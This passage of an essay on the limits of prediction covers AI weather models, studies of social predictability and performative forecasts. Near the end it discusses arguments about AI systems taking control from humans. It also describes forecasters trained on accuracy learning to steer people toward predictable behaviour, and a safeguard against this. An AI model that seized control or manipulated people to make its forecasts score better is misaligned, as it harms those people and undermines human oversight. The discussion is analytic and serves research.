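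The effects of the traffic plan divide in the same way.

| Question | Kind | What the answer depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much will driving grow in ten years? | Second | How drivers respond to extra capacity |
| Will the ring road jam next Tuesday? | First | Where the cars are that morning, and small disturbances |
| How many jams will it have in a year? | Second | Capacity and the total amount of traffic |
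| Which of the three similar streets will decline? | First | Small events, such as a lease that ends in a bad month |
| How many of the city's streets will decline? | Second, unless they tip together | How shoppers respond to faster traffic |

The published forecast for the ring road fits neither kind, because drivers react to it.

The qualification in the last row comes from multistability. Lorenz called a system "intransitive" if it has more than one possible long-run climate, and did not know whether the Earth is such a system. Even predictions of the second kind can fail in an intransitive system. *Rough basin boundaries in high dimension* (2020) examines a slow system that has two stable states and is influenced by a fast chaotic system. The slow system may be perfectly predictable by itself, but the fast one can make it impossible to say which state the slow one will end in. In the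 invented city, shoppers' daily movements might make the balance between the centre and the retail park unpredictable in the same way.

Predictions of the second kind can also be hard because evidence is lacking. Beucler and colleagues report that several AI models reproduce the main features of the atmosphere's recent history, but that some underestimate how much it has warmed. The models also disagree when researchers impose conditions unlike any in the record, such as a uniform rise in sea temperature. Researchers have only one Earth to learn from, and the influences on its climate have changed together. City planners have more evidence because researchers can compare many cities, as Duranton and Turner did, but they lose this advantage when they try something no city has tried before.

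### How far AI has moved a real horizon

Weather provides the best evidence of what a stronger forecaster can do against chaos, because forecasters have measured their errors for decades. The limit on prediction may also be stricter for weather than for the pinball. Under the horizon formula, better measurements always extend the forecast a little. Palmer explains in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024) why this may not be true of the atmosphere. Large storms contain clouds, which contain small eddies, and errors in the smaller motions grow faster and then spread to the larger ones.

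Palmer illustrates this with a model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and forecasts low-pressure systems seven days ahead. Halving the size of the boxes lets the model represent smaller motions. If errors in those motions grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only half of the original seven days. The next halving adds a quarter, and so on:

7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

Many meteorologists think weather forecasts cannot reach beyond about two weeks, however small a model's grid boxes become. Mathematicians have not proved that the equations of fluid motion imply such a limit.

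AI has clearly improved forecasts well inside that limit. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports on a Google DeepMind weather model used by the US National Hurricane Center. Its three-day hurricane forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. A full week before Hurricane Isaias formed, the model also forecast that a tropical cyclone could develop. Isaias struck the United States in October 2026.

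An extra day is valuable to people who have to evacuate. According to Beucler and colleagues, most AI weather models still start from an estimate of the atmosphere that physics-based models help to produce, so the improvement probably comes mostly from better modelling rather than better measurement. If so, the atmosphere contained usable regularities that decades of expert work had not fully exploited. Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" their projections from one run to the next, so human specialists still have to judge which to trust and how to combine them.

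Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model, and worked backwards from weather that had already happened.

1. They ran the model from the recorded state of the atmosphere on a given day.
2. They compared the forecast with what the weather actually did.
3. They calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, and made them.
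4. They repeated this many times while gradually lengthening the forecast.

For 732 starting times in 2020, adjusting the starting state cut the forecast error at ten days by 86% on average. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state.

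This method needs to know the outcome in advance, so it can't be used to make forecasts. Vonich and Hakim present it as evidence that starting states exist from which a month's weather can be forecast, and say that finding them in real time remains an open problem. They also tested the adjusted states in a second AI model, Pangu-Weather, where the average reduction in error peaked at 21% on day four, compared with 62% in GraphCast on the same day. This weakens the result, because much of the adjustment had apparently compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

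A follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), supports this reading. It found that adjusting GraphCast instead of the starting state improved the forecasts by a similar amount. A good fit to past weather therefore cannot show whether the model or the starting state was wrong. Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting state only if it helped both models. This narrowed the gap between the models' average improvements from 64% to 10%, so the method may yet lead to better estimates of the real atmosphere.

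Another reason for caution is that AI weather models could make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that these models lack the very rapid growth of tiny errors that Palmer describes, which they trace to training data that leave out small, fast motions. Vonich and Hakim did, however, compare their forecasts with records of real weather, and they suggest that small errors may affect large weather systems less than meteorologists have assumed. The two-week limit is therefore in more doubt than it was, but no forecast of individual days' weather made in advance has yet beaten it by a wide margin.

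The same missing detail appears to be a major reason AI models forecast so well. Hassanzadeh and colleagues compared versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. The version with one-hour steps reproduced the growth of errors more realistically than the one with 24-hour steps, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. The coarser model had learned the average effect of small motions on large ones without following each one. This complicates Sotala's case for simulations with thousands of variables. A planner that tracked every shopper might forecast a city's total traffic less well than one that had learned how crowds usually respond.

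### Does the argument prove too much?

Critics of the argument from chaos object that it would also show that humans cannot plan well. The argument is that plans depend on predictions, that chaotic systems are common and cannot be predicted, and that no AI could therefore plan well enough to be called superintelligent. People nevertheless plan well enough to run railways and land probes on other planets, by relying on the parts of the world that are regular.

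To show that a machine could do little better, the argument must also establish that humans have already found most of the regularities there are. Nobody has shown this. A proof would have to allow for the progress that human science will presumably keep making, and rule out every way of avoiding or altering a chaotic system.

The history of weather forecasting supports the critics on this point. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention an earlier estimate that forecasting the weather from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records, but today's AI models learn from about 40 years. The estimate applied only to one method, which was to search the records for a past day almost identical to the present one. Neural networks instead learn general patterns of change.

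But the objection does not refute Heninger and Johnson's claim that some tasks have a ceiling. Neither people nor machines can predict the pinball's path after 12 bounces, and success at predicting other things does not change that. The critics refute only the inference from "some things are unpredictable for everyone" to "a stronger planner would foresee little more than we do".

The argument for unpredictability therefore fails in some cases. Its first step, that systemic effects depend on the path a society takes, is wrong for effects such as the new traffic, which depends on how drivers as a group respond to capacity. Its second step, that nobody can predict the path far ahead, holds wherever errors grow quickly relative to the period that matters to the user. Where errors grow slowly, even logarithmic gains can be worth having. If errors in forecasting a street's fortunes doubled once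 a year, a planner that started with an eighth of the usual error could forecast three years further ahead, which might cover the rest of a shopkeeper's lease.

The first premise of the argument for foresight still holds for most effects of the second kind, and the hurricane forecasts provide some support for the premise that a stronger planner would find more of them. For effects of the first kind beyond the horizon, any planner can offer at most a probability, but that can still be enough to act on. Palmer describes how aid agencies now decide in advance how likely a disaster must be before they respond, and send food and medicine when the forecast passes that level, before the storm arrives.

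## How predictable social outcomes have proved when measured

Meteorologists can use equations for the atmosphere to estimate how quickly forecast errors grow. Nobody has such equations for a shopping street or a family, so researchers study how predictable society is by making forecasts, measuring the errors and trying to work out how much of the error anyone could have avoided.

*Irreducible error* is the forecasting error that would remain with the best possible model and all obtainable data. The argument that social outcomes are unpredictable in principle assumes that this error is large. If it is small, a stronger planner might predict those outcomes much better than people have.

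Suppose a planner has records of 100 shopping streets that look identical on paper, and 30 of them will decline. The best forecast it can make from these records is a 30% chance for each street. If decline counts as 1 and survival as 0, the average squared error is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A planner with a worse model might give each street a 50% chance, and its error would be 0.25. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, express this division in general form:

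E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Here Y is the outcome, X is everything the forecaster knows about a case, f(X) is the forecast, E is the average, and Var is the variance. The first term on the right is the variation among cases that look identical, which is 0.21 in the example. The second term, the other 0.04, is learning error, which comes from the distance between the forecast and the true average of those cases.

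Lundberg and colleagues call the first term irreducible error, but it is irreducible only for a given set of data. Suppose the planner obtains the streets' lease dates. Leases end soon on 40 streets, 24 of which will decline, and later on the other 60, six of which will decline. Forecasting 60% for the first group and 10% for the second lowers the error from 0.21 to 0.15. By the stricter definition above, that 0.06 was never irreducible, because the planner could have collected the lease dates.

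Researchers often report accuracy as R²:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the forecasts) / (squared error of always predicting the average)

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the average every time. The forecasts that use lease dates score 1 − 0.15/0.21, or 0.29. Someone who saw only this score could not tell whether the remaining error came from chance, from another missing record or from a poor model.

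Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that the same is true of any such score. They trace forecasting error to imperfect models, badly measured outcomes, missing or badly measured predictors, and chance. Measuring the part due to chance requires first removing all the others, and nobody can be sure of having done that. They therefore think researchers should say only how predictable something is with current data and methods. On this view, a low score can't prove the argument for unpredictability, since better data might raise it. But a planner may never get that data, so the possibility of it doesn't prove the argument for foresight. Running the same piece of history several times would help, because researchers could see how much the results differ.

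### The same songs in eight worlds

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports an experiment on a music website called Music Lab. The researchers offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 visitors, most of them teenagers and young adults, who could listen to songs, rate them and download them. A fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Each world started with no downloads.

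The experiment had two versions. In the first, each visitor saw the songs in a random order. In the second, visitors who could see the download counts also saw the songs ranked by popularity, which made other people's choices harder to ignore.

The researchers measured a song's success by its share of all downloads in its world. They compared the worlds two at a time and averaged the differences in each song's share. Even if quality alone determined success, the shares would differ slightly by chance, because each world had only about 700 visitors. To measure this chance variation, the researchers split the group that saw no counts into random halves, each about as large as a world, and compared those too. The eight worlds differed from one another significantly more than the halves did, and the differences were larger in the second version.

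Quality still mattered, since the songs that visitors liked best when choosing independently rarely did badly in any world and the least liked rarely did well. But Salganik, Dodds and Watts found that almost any other result was possible, and concluded that such markets have inherent limits on prediction, however much skill or information a forecaster has. Taken literally, this is slightly too strong, because the worlds contained different people who arrived in different orders, and a forecaster who knew each visitor's tastes and time of arrival could presumably have done better. No one could have obtained that information before the site opened, however, so the error was irreducible in practice.

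Which song wins is a path question. The researchers also answered an average question, whether downloads would become more concentrated on a few songs. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have equal shares and close to 1 when one song has nearly all the downloads. In both versions of the experiment, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that saw no counts. Inequality was also higher in the second version than in the first, although part of that increase could reflect a change in the audience, which went from 36% to 74% female.

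A planner could have forecast the rise in inequality, because mathematical models of people who copy one another had already predicted it. Its size would have been harder to forecast without a trial. If the website's owner had asked for a summary of the plan to display download counts, an honest planner could have written: "A few songs will get a larger share of downloads than they otherwise would. They probably won't be the songs people like least, but I can't tell you which ones." Like the warning about the three shopping streets, this would help the owner more than it would help any one band.

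People can sometimes influence an outcome they cannot predict. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 participants, showed visitors counts that reversed the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

### How far a tweet will spread

*Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) examines information cascades, in which one person shares something, some of the people who see it share it again, and so on. Because events outside a laboratory happen only once, the paper combines a very large set of real data with a repeatable simulation.

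"Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems" used 852 million tweets with links, posted in February 2015. Models trained on the first three weeks predicted how many times people would retweet each link posted in the last week, using only information available before the tweet began to spread. Many earlier studies had used data from a tweet's first few hours. That makes prediction much easier because early success tends to continue, but someone who has to approve a plan before it starts has no such data.

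A tweet's content was almost useless for prediction, with R² below 0.05 even after the link's past success was added. Basic facts about the author, such as the number of followers, raised R² to nearly 0.2, and the success of the author's earlier tweets raised it to 0.42. The highest R², on a subset of tweets with complete data, was 0.48. An author's past success alone predicted almost as well as all the information combined, so Martin and colleagues doubted that more data would help much.

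A simulated network of 7 million accounts provides an estimate of the limit on forecasting accuracy. Each message had a fixed chance of passing from one account to the next. Every combination of message and starting account was run 1,000 times from identical conditions, so any differences between those runs came from luck. When all messages were equally catchy, a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the starting conditions would have scored 0.93. When catchiness varied by 15%, the best possible score fell to 0.60, even for a forecaster who knew exactly how catchy each message was. This is probably because catchier messages occasionally spread very far, and the sizes of these large cascades vary the most.

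Small errors in the forecaster's knowledge also made predictions considerably worse. In one setting, the score fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the error in estimating catchiness rose from 20% to 30%.

The best model for Twitter had reached four-fifths of the predictive ceiling if that ceiling was 0.60, but only about half if it was 0.93. Martin and colleagues think realistic limits are close to what they measured, but acknowledge that their simulation greatly simplifies how people share things. The finding that perfect knowledge of the starting conditions did not allow perfect prediction, even in a system much simpler than a city, is better supported.

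In one study of Twitter, a model explained only about a third of the variation in the size of individual cascades. But on average, its predicted sizes matched the actual sizes almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.98.

### Six years in a child's life

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how much difference better methods make when everyone has the same data. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results. The organisers gave 160 teams 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 American families, collected between a child's birth and age nine. For half of the families, the teams also received six outcomes from when the child was 15, including the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had to predict these outcomes for the other families.

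The best entries had an R² of about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than it would have been if a team had predicted the average for every child. The organisers also built a benchmark from four variables chosen by an expert: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status, her education, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The benchmark did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many others.

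The teams used a wide range of methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the true outcomes. They tended to fail on the same families, usually those with unusual outcomes. This suggests that a better method would not have helped much with these data. Because all the teams worked from the same records, the results can't show whether the errors came from chance or from facts that nobody had recorded. Sara McLanahan, a sociologist who helped organise the challenge, told Princeton SPIA (2020), the university's school of public affairs, that either luck matters a great deal in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack some important variables. She thought it was too early to know which.

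To learn why the best model made errors, Lundberg and colleagues held 114 interviews with members of 40 families. They chose many families whose children had done much better or much worse at school than the model predicted. To reduce bias, the main interviewer did not know the child's actual or predicted grades. The interviews revealed three kinds of reasons for the errors.

Some important events happened after the data ended. Bella had a happy childhood, but her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. A smaller event threw off the prediction for Charles, who attended an online school. During the one term used to measure his grades, he studied in the basement, where he often played video games. The model had predicted an average grade of 3.15 out of 4, and he got 1.75. His mother then banned him from working downstairs, and his grades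 recovered.

Other facts existed in time to be recorded, but the survey did not cover them. An elderly neighbour had got Lola ready for school every morning while her mother was in trouble, and her grandparents later took Lola and her mother in. The model predicted 3.04 for Lola, and she got 3.75. The survey also measured some things too coarsely. Hennessey answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option available, but the two fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out.

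Under the stricter definition, only the first kind of error might be irreducible. A planner with better records could have known about Lola's neighbour and Hennessey's home life, but could hardly have foreseen a sudden death years ahead. The interviews can't show how much each kind of error contributes overall, because hindsight may make some events look more decisive than they were, and 40 families are too few to measure how common each cause is. Lundberg and colleagues found no small set of extra questions that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions.

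Recording more variables reduces the variation among people who look identical, but it can also increase learning error unless the number of cases grows. With 12,942 yes-or-no variables, there are far more possible combinations than people who have ever lived, so a model can't learn from past cases what usually happens to people with a particular combination. Even a model that uses only 1,000 variables, singly and in pairs, must estimate 500,500 quantities, and the teams had outcomes for only 2,121 children.

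Questions about averages are less affected because, as Lundberg and colleagues note, researchers can estimate a group's average well even when its members differ widely.

### Whether newer methods have raised the scores

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) returned to the families behind the 2020 results with far more computing and better-prepared data, and still predicted most outcomes poorly. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, they trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes at age 15. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. A benchmark using only one variable was nearly as good as the full procedure, with a median difference of 0.01.

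A few outcomes were much more predictable, such as the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). But a simple model that used only a child's sex and height percentile at nine predicted height at 15 about as well as the winning model. Scores that combined several survey answers were also somewhat more predictable than single answers (median 0.06 compared with 0.02), probably because random errors in the answers partly cancel out.

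Cantrell and colleagues predicted the outcomes both studies covered about as well as the winners of the original challenge did. But they used established machine-learning methods, and say it is still an open question how newer ones would perform on these data.

A Dutch challenge did include newer methods. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register*, asked 147 researchers to predict who would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams worked with a survey of 1,382 people whose outcomes were known, and others with government records covering about 6 million. The organisers scored entries with the F1 measure:

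F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of predicted parents who had a child, and recall is the share of actual parents the model identified. A perfect model scores 1 on both.

With the government records, the best model, an established type that combines many decision trees, scored 0.59. Two newer approaches each scored 0.57. One was a transformer (the kind of neural network behind modern language models) trained on sequences of life events. The other was a large language model given people's histories as text. More cases would not have helped much, because the decision-tree model's accuracy hardly improved once it had been trained on about 100,000 people.

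The best model for the much smaller survey scored 0.76. Births were more common in that group, which makes a high score easier, but the survey model was still slightly ahead after adjusting for this. Its main advantage was that the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children. A simple model using only those answers scored 0.64. A planner may therefore gain more from asking people about their plans than from using a more powerful model.

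Sivak and colleagues also estimated the best score any forecaster could achieve. They simulated a population in which the forecaster knew everyone's age, relationship status and wish for a child, and only biological chance remained. Couples who tried for a baby might take one month or three years to conceive, some pregnancies failed, and so did some contraception. The maximum score was between 0.86 and 0.94 for the survey and 0.88 and 0.96 for the government records, depending on how many births resulted from failed contraception.

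The gap between 0.76 and 0.86 suggests room for improvement. The true ceiling may be lower, because the simulation leaves out chance events in people's work, health and relationships, and assumes that nobody changes their mind. However, better biological data might make some of what looks like chance predictable.

These results do not suggest that newer methods have brought forecasts of individual lives much closer to the ceiling. They don't settle what the strongest current models could do, because the teams submitted their entries in 2024 and language models have improved greatly since then. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a 24-billion-parameter language model on life histories written as text, so that it could add what it had already learned about people to the limited data in a survey. This might help with the shortage of cases that Lundberg and colleagues describe.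 It is less clear that it would help where the main problem is missing information, since the Dutch language model had millions of cases to learn from and still did not beat the decision trees.

### Does greater intelligence stop paying?

The benchmarks in these studies did surprisingly well against far more elaborate models. In their 2022 essay on whether AI systems could take control from humans, Barak and Edelman build a general argument on this kind of pattern.

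1. The further ahead a forecast looks, the larger its error becomes.
2. A simple rule, such as predicting the historical average, has an error that stops growing at some level.
3. The error of a sophisticated forecast rises until it reaches that level, after which sophistication brings no benefit.
4. Leading a company or a country depends on consequences that lie far ahead and involve many people.
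5. Greater intelligence will therefore bring less advantage in leadership than in work with quick, checkable results, such as engineering.

To illustrate the first three steps with invented numbers, suppose that predicting the average gives an error of 10 points. A human analyst's error starts at 1 point and a stronger planner's at half a point, and both double every year. Each switches to predicting the average once their own forecast's error exceeds 10 points.

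| Years ahead | Analyst's error | Planner's error | Planner's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The planner's advantage grows for three years and then disappears. Barak and Edelman also expect AI to have a "sweet spot" at horizons that are not too long. How far ahead it lies depends on how quickly errors grow, as in the horizon formula, so the argument for superhuman foresight is much stronger for some effects than others.

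A reader of the essay made a related point about scientific programmes that last for decades. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. Such work takes a long time, but it doesn't depend on predicting how millions of people will behave. AI Impacts similarly argues that the argument's "time horizon" should account for how chaotic or complex a system is.

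Barak and Edelman illustrate their conclusion with two ways of using AI to run a company. An AI adviser simulates the effects of possible decisions and explains how each would improve something measurable. It might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and a human would decide whether to do so. An AI chief executive follows a long strategy that has no short explanation, like a chess program that sacrifices its queen because of thousands of possible continuations. The company would have to trust the AI blindly and would benefit only if it followed the strategy to the end.

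An approver could read a useful summary of the adviser's plan, but perhaps not of the chief executive's. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that plans like the chief executive's would work in the real world, because unexpected events would disrupt them. They also note that checking an argument is usually easier than finding it. For example, physicists needed generations to discover quantum mechanics but now teach it to undergraduates. If systemic effects are similar, a planner could often explain an effect that no human analyst would have found.

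Barak and Edelman's evidence about leadership comes from Sweden, where the army tested the cognitive ability of young men. Those who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, economists 1.0, and lawyers and judges 0.9. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees had scored 0.85, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. Large firms paid their chief executives about three times what doctors earned, so they had a strong incentive to choose well. If processing information were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, around three standard deviations above average.

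AI Impacts objects that even if each extra unit of intelligence brings less benefit in a chaotic system, reaching the best possible performance may still take a lot of skill. Finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to use them can be very difficult. In the invented city, perhaps no planner can beat a base rate when predicting which street will decline, but choosing the right base rate could require comparing hundreds of cities and working out which are really similar.

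AI Impacts offers another explanation for the Swedish figures: leaders may need charisma or other qualities that are hard to find together with exceptional intelligence, so firms accept less of one to get more of the other. If so, the figures would be weak evidence of how useful intelligence is in itself. They also cover only humans, so they can't show what would happen far beyond the human range. AI Impacts concludes that Barak and Edelman have given a reason to expect a smaller gap between humans and advanced AI, but not one close to zero.

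Another objection, from a comment below the essay, is that an AI system needs only one long-term strategy that works much better than anything humans can devise, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such strategy exists. This is a serious problem for their claim about AI taking control, because a system with its own goals could look for the few predictable parts of the world and ignore the rest. A planner that has to list a plan's effects can't be so selective, because many of them will be hard to predict. But one predictable effect that every human analyst had missed could be reason enough to reject a plan, even if the planner could say nothing useful about fifty others.

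## Forecasts and plans that change what they predict

The families in the Fragile Families Challenge never saw the teams' predictions, so the predictions could not affect the children's grades. But people see many of a planner's forecasts and act on them. In the invented city, the ring road might well have been clear at a quarter past eight if the city had not published the forecast. Weather forecasters don't have this problem, because publishing a storm's predicted path does not change where the storm goes.

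In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority would change economic activity, and with it the outcome it was meant to predict (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*). He thought this made economic forecasting impossible, and he considered it a basic difference between forecasting natural and social events.

The ring-road forecast was *self-defeating*, meaning that it made itself less accurate. Forecasts can also be *self-fulfilling*, making themselves more accurate. If a bank predicts that a borrower may default and so charges a higher interest rate, the extra cost makes default more likely. Election polls could have either effect. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues describe some voters who move towards the leading party and others who move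 towards the one that is behind.

### Forecasts that come true after publication

Two papers from 1954 were replies to this kind of pessimism. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied prices, while Herbert Simon studied election forecasts. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which can, and asked whether a public prediction could still come true after people reacted to it.

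Suppose drivers entering the invented city choose between routes A and B. Without a forecast, 80% take route A. Each percentage point in the published forecast for route A then puts off half a percentage point of drivers:

share taking route A = 0.8 − 0.5 × published share

If the planner publishes its private forecast of 80%, only 40% of drivers take route A. If it publishes 40% the next day, 60% take it. If it publishes 53.3%, the forecast deters 26.7% of drivers, which lowers the share on route A from 80% to 53.3%, so the forecast is correct. The planner finds this number by setting the published share equal to the resulting share and solving, which gives 0.8 / 1.5.

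Such a number exists whenever the outcome lies between fixed limits and the public's reaction is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast causes only a small change in the outcome. On a square graph with the published share along the bottom and the resulting share up the side, correct forecasts lie on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The public's reaction is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge, so it must touch the diagonal. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for forecasts of several quantities at once.

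If people's reaction to a forecast jumps at some threshold, there may be no forecast that comes true. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that can be adapted to traffic. Suppose all drivers take route A if the published forecast of the share who will take it is below 50%, and none do otherwise. Every forecast below 50% then produces a share of 100%, and every other forecast produces 0%. Real crowds usually react more smoothly, because drivers differ in how much congestion they will tolerate. However, the reaction could jump like this if most drivers used one navigation app that sent them all the same way.

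Even if a correct public forecast exists, the planner may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know how people will react, including how far they will believe the forecast. If drivers in the example believed it only half as much, each percentage point in the forecast would deter a quarter of a percentage point of drivers. Publishing 53.3% would then produce 66.7%, and the correct forecast would be 64%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of an economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

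Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of predicting social events arise even when the forecast is kept private. Palacio-Vera finds that this is true only when enough people are "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road because they expect others to take it. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like bank customers who withdraw their money because they expect everyone else to. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even when a correct private one is impossible.

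Suppose the planner has no idea which of the three shopping streets will decline, but announces that it will be the northern one. Shopkeepers there do not renew their leases, shoppers go elsewhere, and the announcement comes true. The planner appears to have answered a path question that nobody could have answered without announcing the answer, but naming either of the other streets might have worked just as well. A record of accurate public forecasts is therefore weak evidence of foresight when the people concerned tend to follow the forecaster.

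### Learning from the public's reaction

A planner that does not know how drivers will react can publish a forecast, see what happens and try again. In the first example, if it always publishes the last observed share, its forecasts run 80%, 40%, 60%, 50%, 55%, 52.5% and so on, each half as far from 53.3% as the one before.

Perdomo and colleagues worked out when this happens in machine learning, where developers often retrain a model on data that the previous version has influenced. They call predictions *performative* if they influence the outcome. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that appear after people start using it, so retraining would leave it unchanged. Repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if

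ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. γ is the minimum curvature of the penalty for errors as the model changes, and β limits how fast the penalty's slope changes with the model or the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the traffic example, with a squared-error penalty, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that ε is less than 1. Since ε is 0.5, each round halves the distance.

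If drivers react more strongly, the forecasts may never settle. Suppose the share taking route A is 1.3 minus 1.5 times the published share, limited to between 0% and 100%. A forecast of 52% would be correct, but a planner that starts at 60% and keeps publishing the last result will see shares of 40%, 70%, 25%, 92.5% and 0%, after which the share alternates between 100% and 0%. A planner that understood the reaction could publish 52% on the first day. A more cautious planner could move its forecast only 40% of the way towards each result, which in this case would take it from 60% to 52% in one step. Better modelling is therefore useful even when the forecast affects the outcome.

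Researchers have since applied the idea beyond traffic and credit. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) includes results on language models, which developers may train on text from earlier models.

A stable forecast is not always the one with the smallest error. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With numbers chosen for illustration, suppose the chance of heads is

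0.7 + 0.2 × (forecast − 0.5)

A forecast of 75% makes the true chance 75%, so it is exactly right, and its average squared error is 0.1875. A forecast of 83.3% raises the true chance to only 76.7%, so it is too high. But its average squared error is slightly smaller, about 0.183, because the exaggerated forecast makes the outcome less uncertain.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce error. *Learning* means describing the present situation better, and *steering* means changing the situation so that it is easier to predict. A test that measures only accuracy rewards both. If developers train a planner on such a test, they may get one that pushes people towards predictable behaviour, and its forecasts will score better as a result. One possible safeguard for AI forecasting systems, examined in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, is to block the part of the training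 signal that passes through the forecast's effect on the world. The system then learns to give forecasts that match what it expects to happen given that it has made them. This removes the reward for exaggeration, but if several forecasts would fulfil themselves, as with the three streets, somebody still has to decide which one to publish.

### Opponents who predict each other

Morgenstern also described a case in which no forecast can be held with confidence. In a story by Arthur Conan Doyle, Sherlock Holmes flees London on a train to Dover, and his enemy Professor Moriarty follows on another. Holmes can get off at Canterbury or continue to Dover. If Moriarty expects him in Dover, Holmes should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty may realise this and stop at Canterbury, in which case Holmes should stay on the train, and so on. Being cleverer would help Holmes against a duller pursuer, but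 if both men became equally cleverer, neither would get closer to an answer.

The fixed-point result gives Holmes no certain answer because a small change in Moriarty's plans can switch Holmes's best choice from one station to the other. In 1944, John von Neumann and Morgenstern found a solution in probabilities. Given the values they assigned to each outcome, Holmes should get off at Canterbury and Moriarty should go to Dover, each with a probability of 60%. Neither man could then gain by learning the other's probabilities. The solution predicts how often Holmes would get off at each station over many such journeys, but not with certainty where he will get off on this one.

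This solution assumes that each man knows how much the other values every outcome. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) shows what can happen without that knowledge, using a game in which two players, A and B, each show heads or tails every day. A wants the coins to match and B wants them to differ. The loser buys the winner a snack, and the coins shown determine which one. Neither player knows how much the other likes each snack. In the simplest version, the players care only about the present day.

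1. If A confidently predicts tails, A will certainly play tails. A good predictor in B's position would foresee this and play heads, so A's prediction would be wrong.
2. Both players can therefore predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random.
3. A rational player chooses at random only when heads and tails seem exactly equally good.
4. Whether they seem equally good depends on the player's tastes and on a prediction from the record of past play. Only finitely many records are possible on a given day, while tastes can vary continuously, so the probability of an exact tie is zero.

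The full theorem also covers players who care about the future, and it holds whatever they believe at the start and however they learn. It applies to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to choose at random among all their options. Each player's payoffs must also differ from those of such a game by small random amounts that only that player knows. Both players must be perfectly rational and learn about each other only from each other's actions. Under these conditions, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning that the average squared error of that player's predictions never shrinks to zero. According to the published abstract, predictions are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time", which need not be most of the time.

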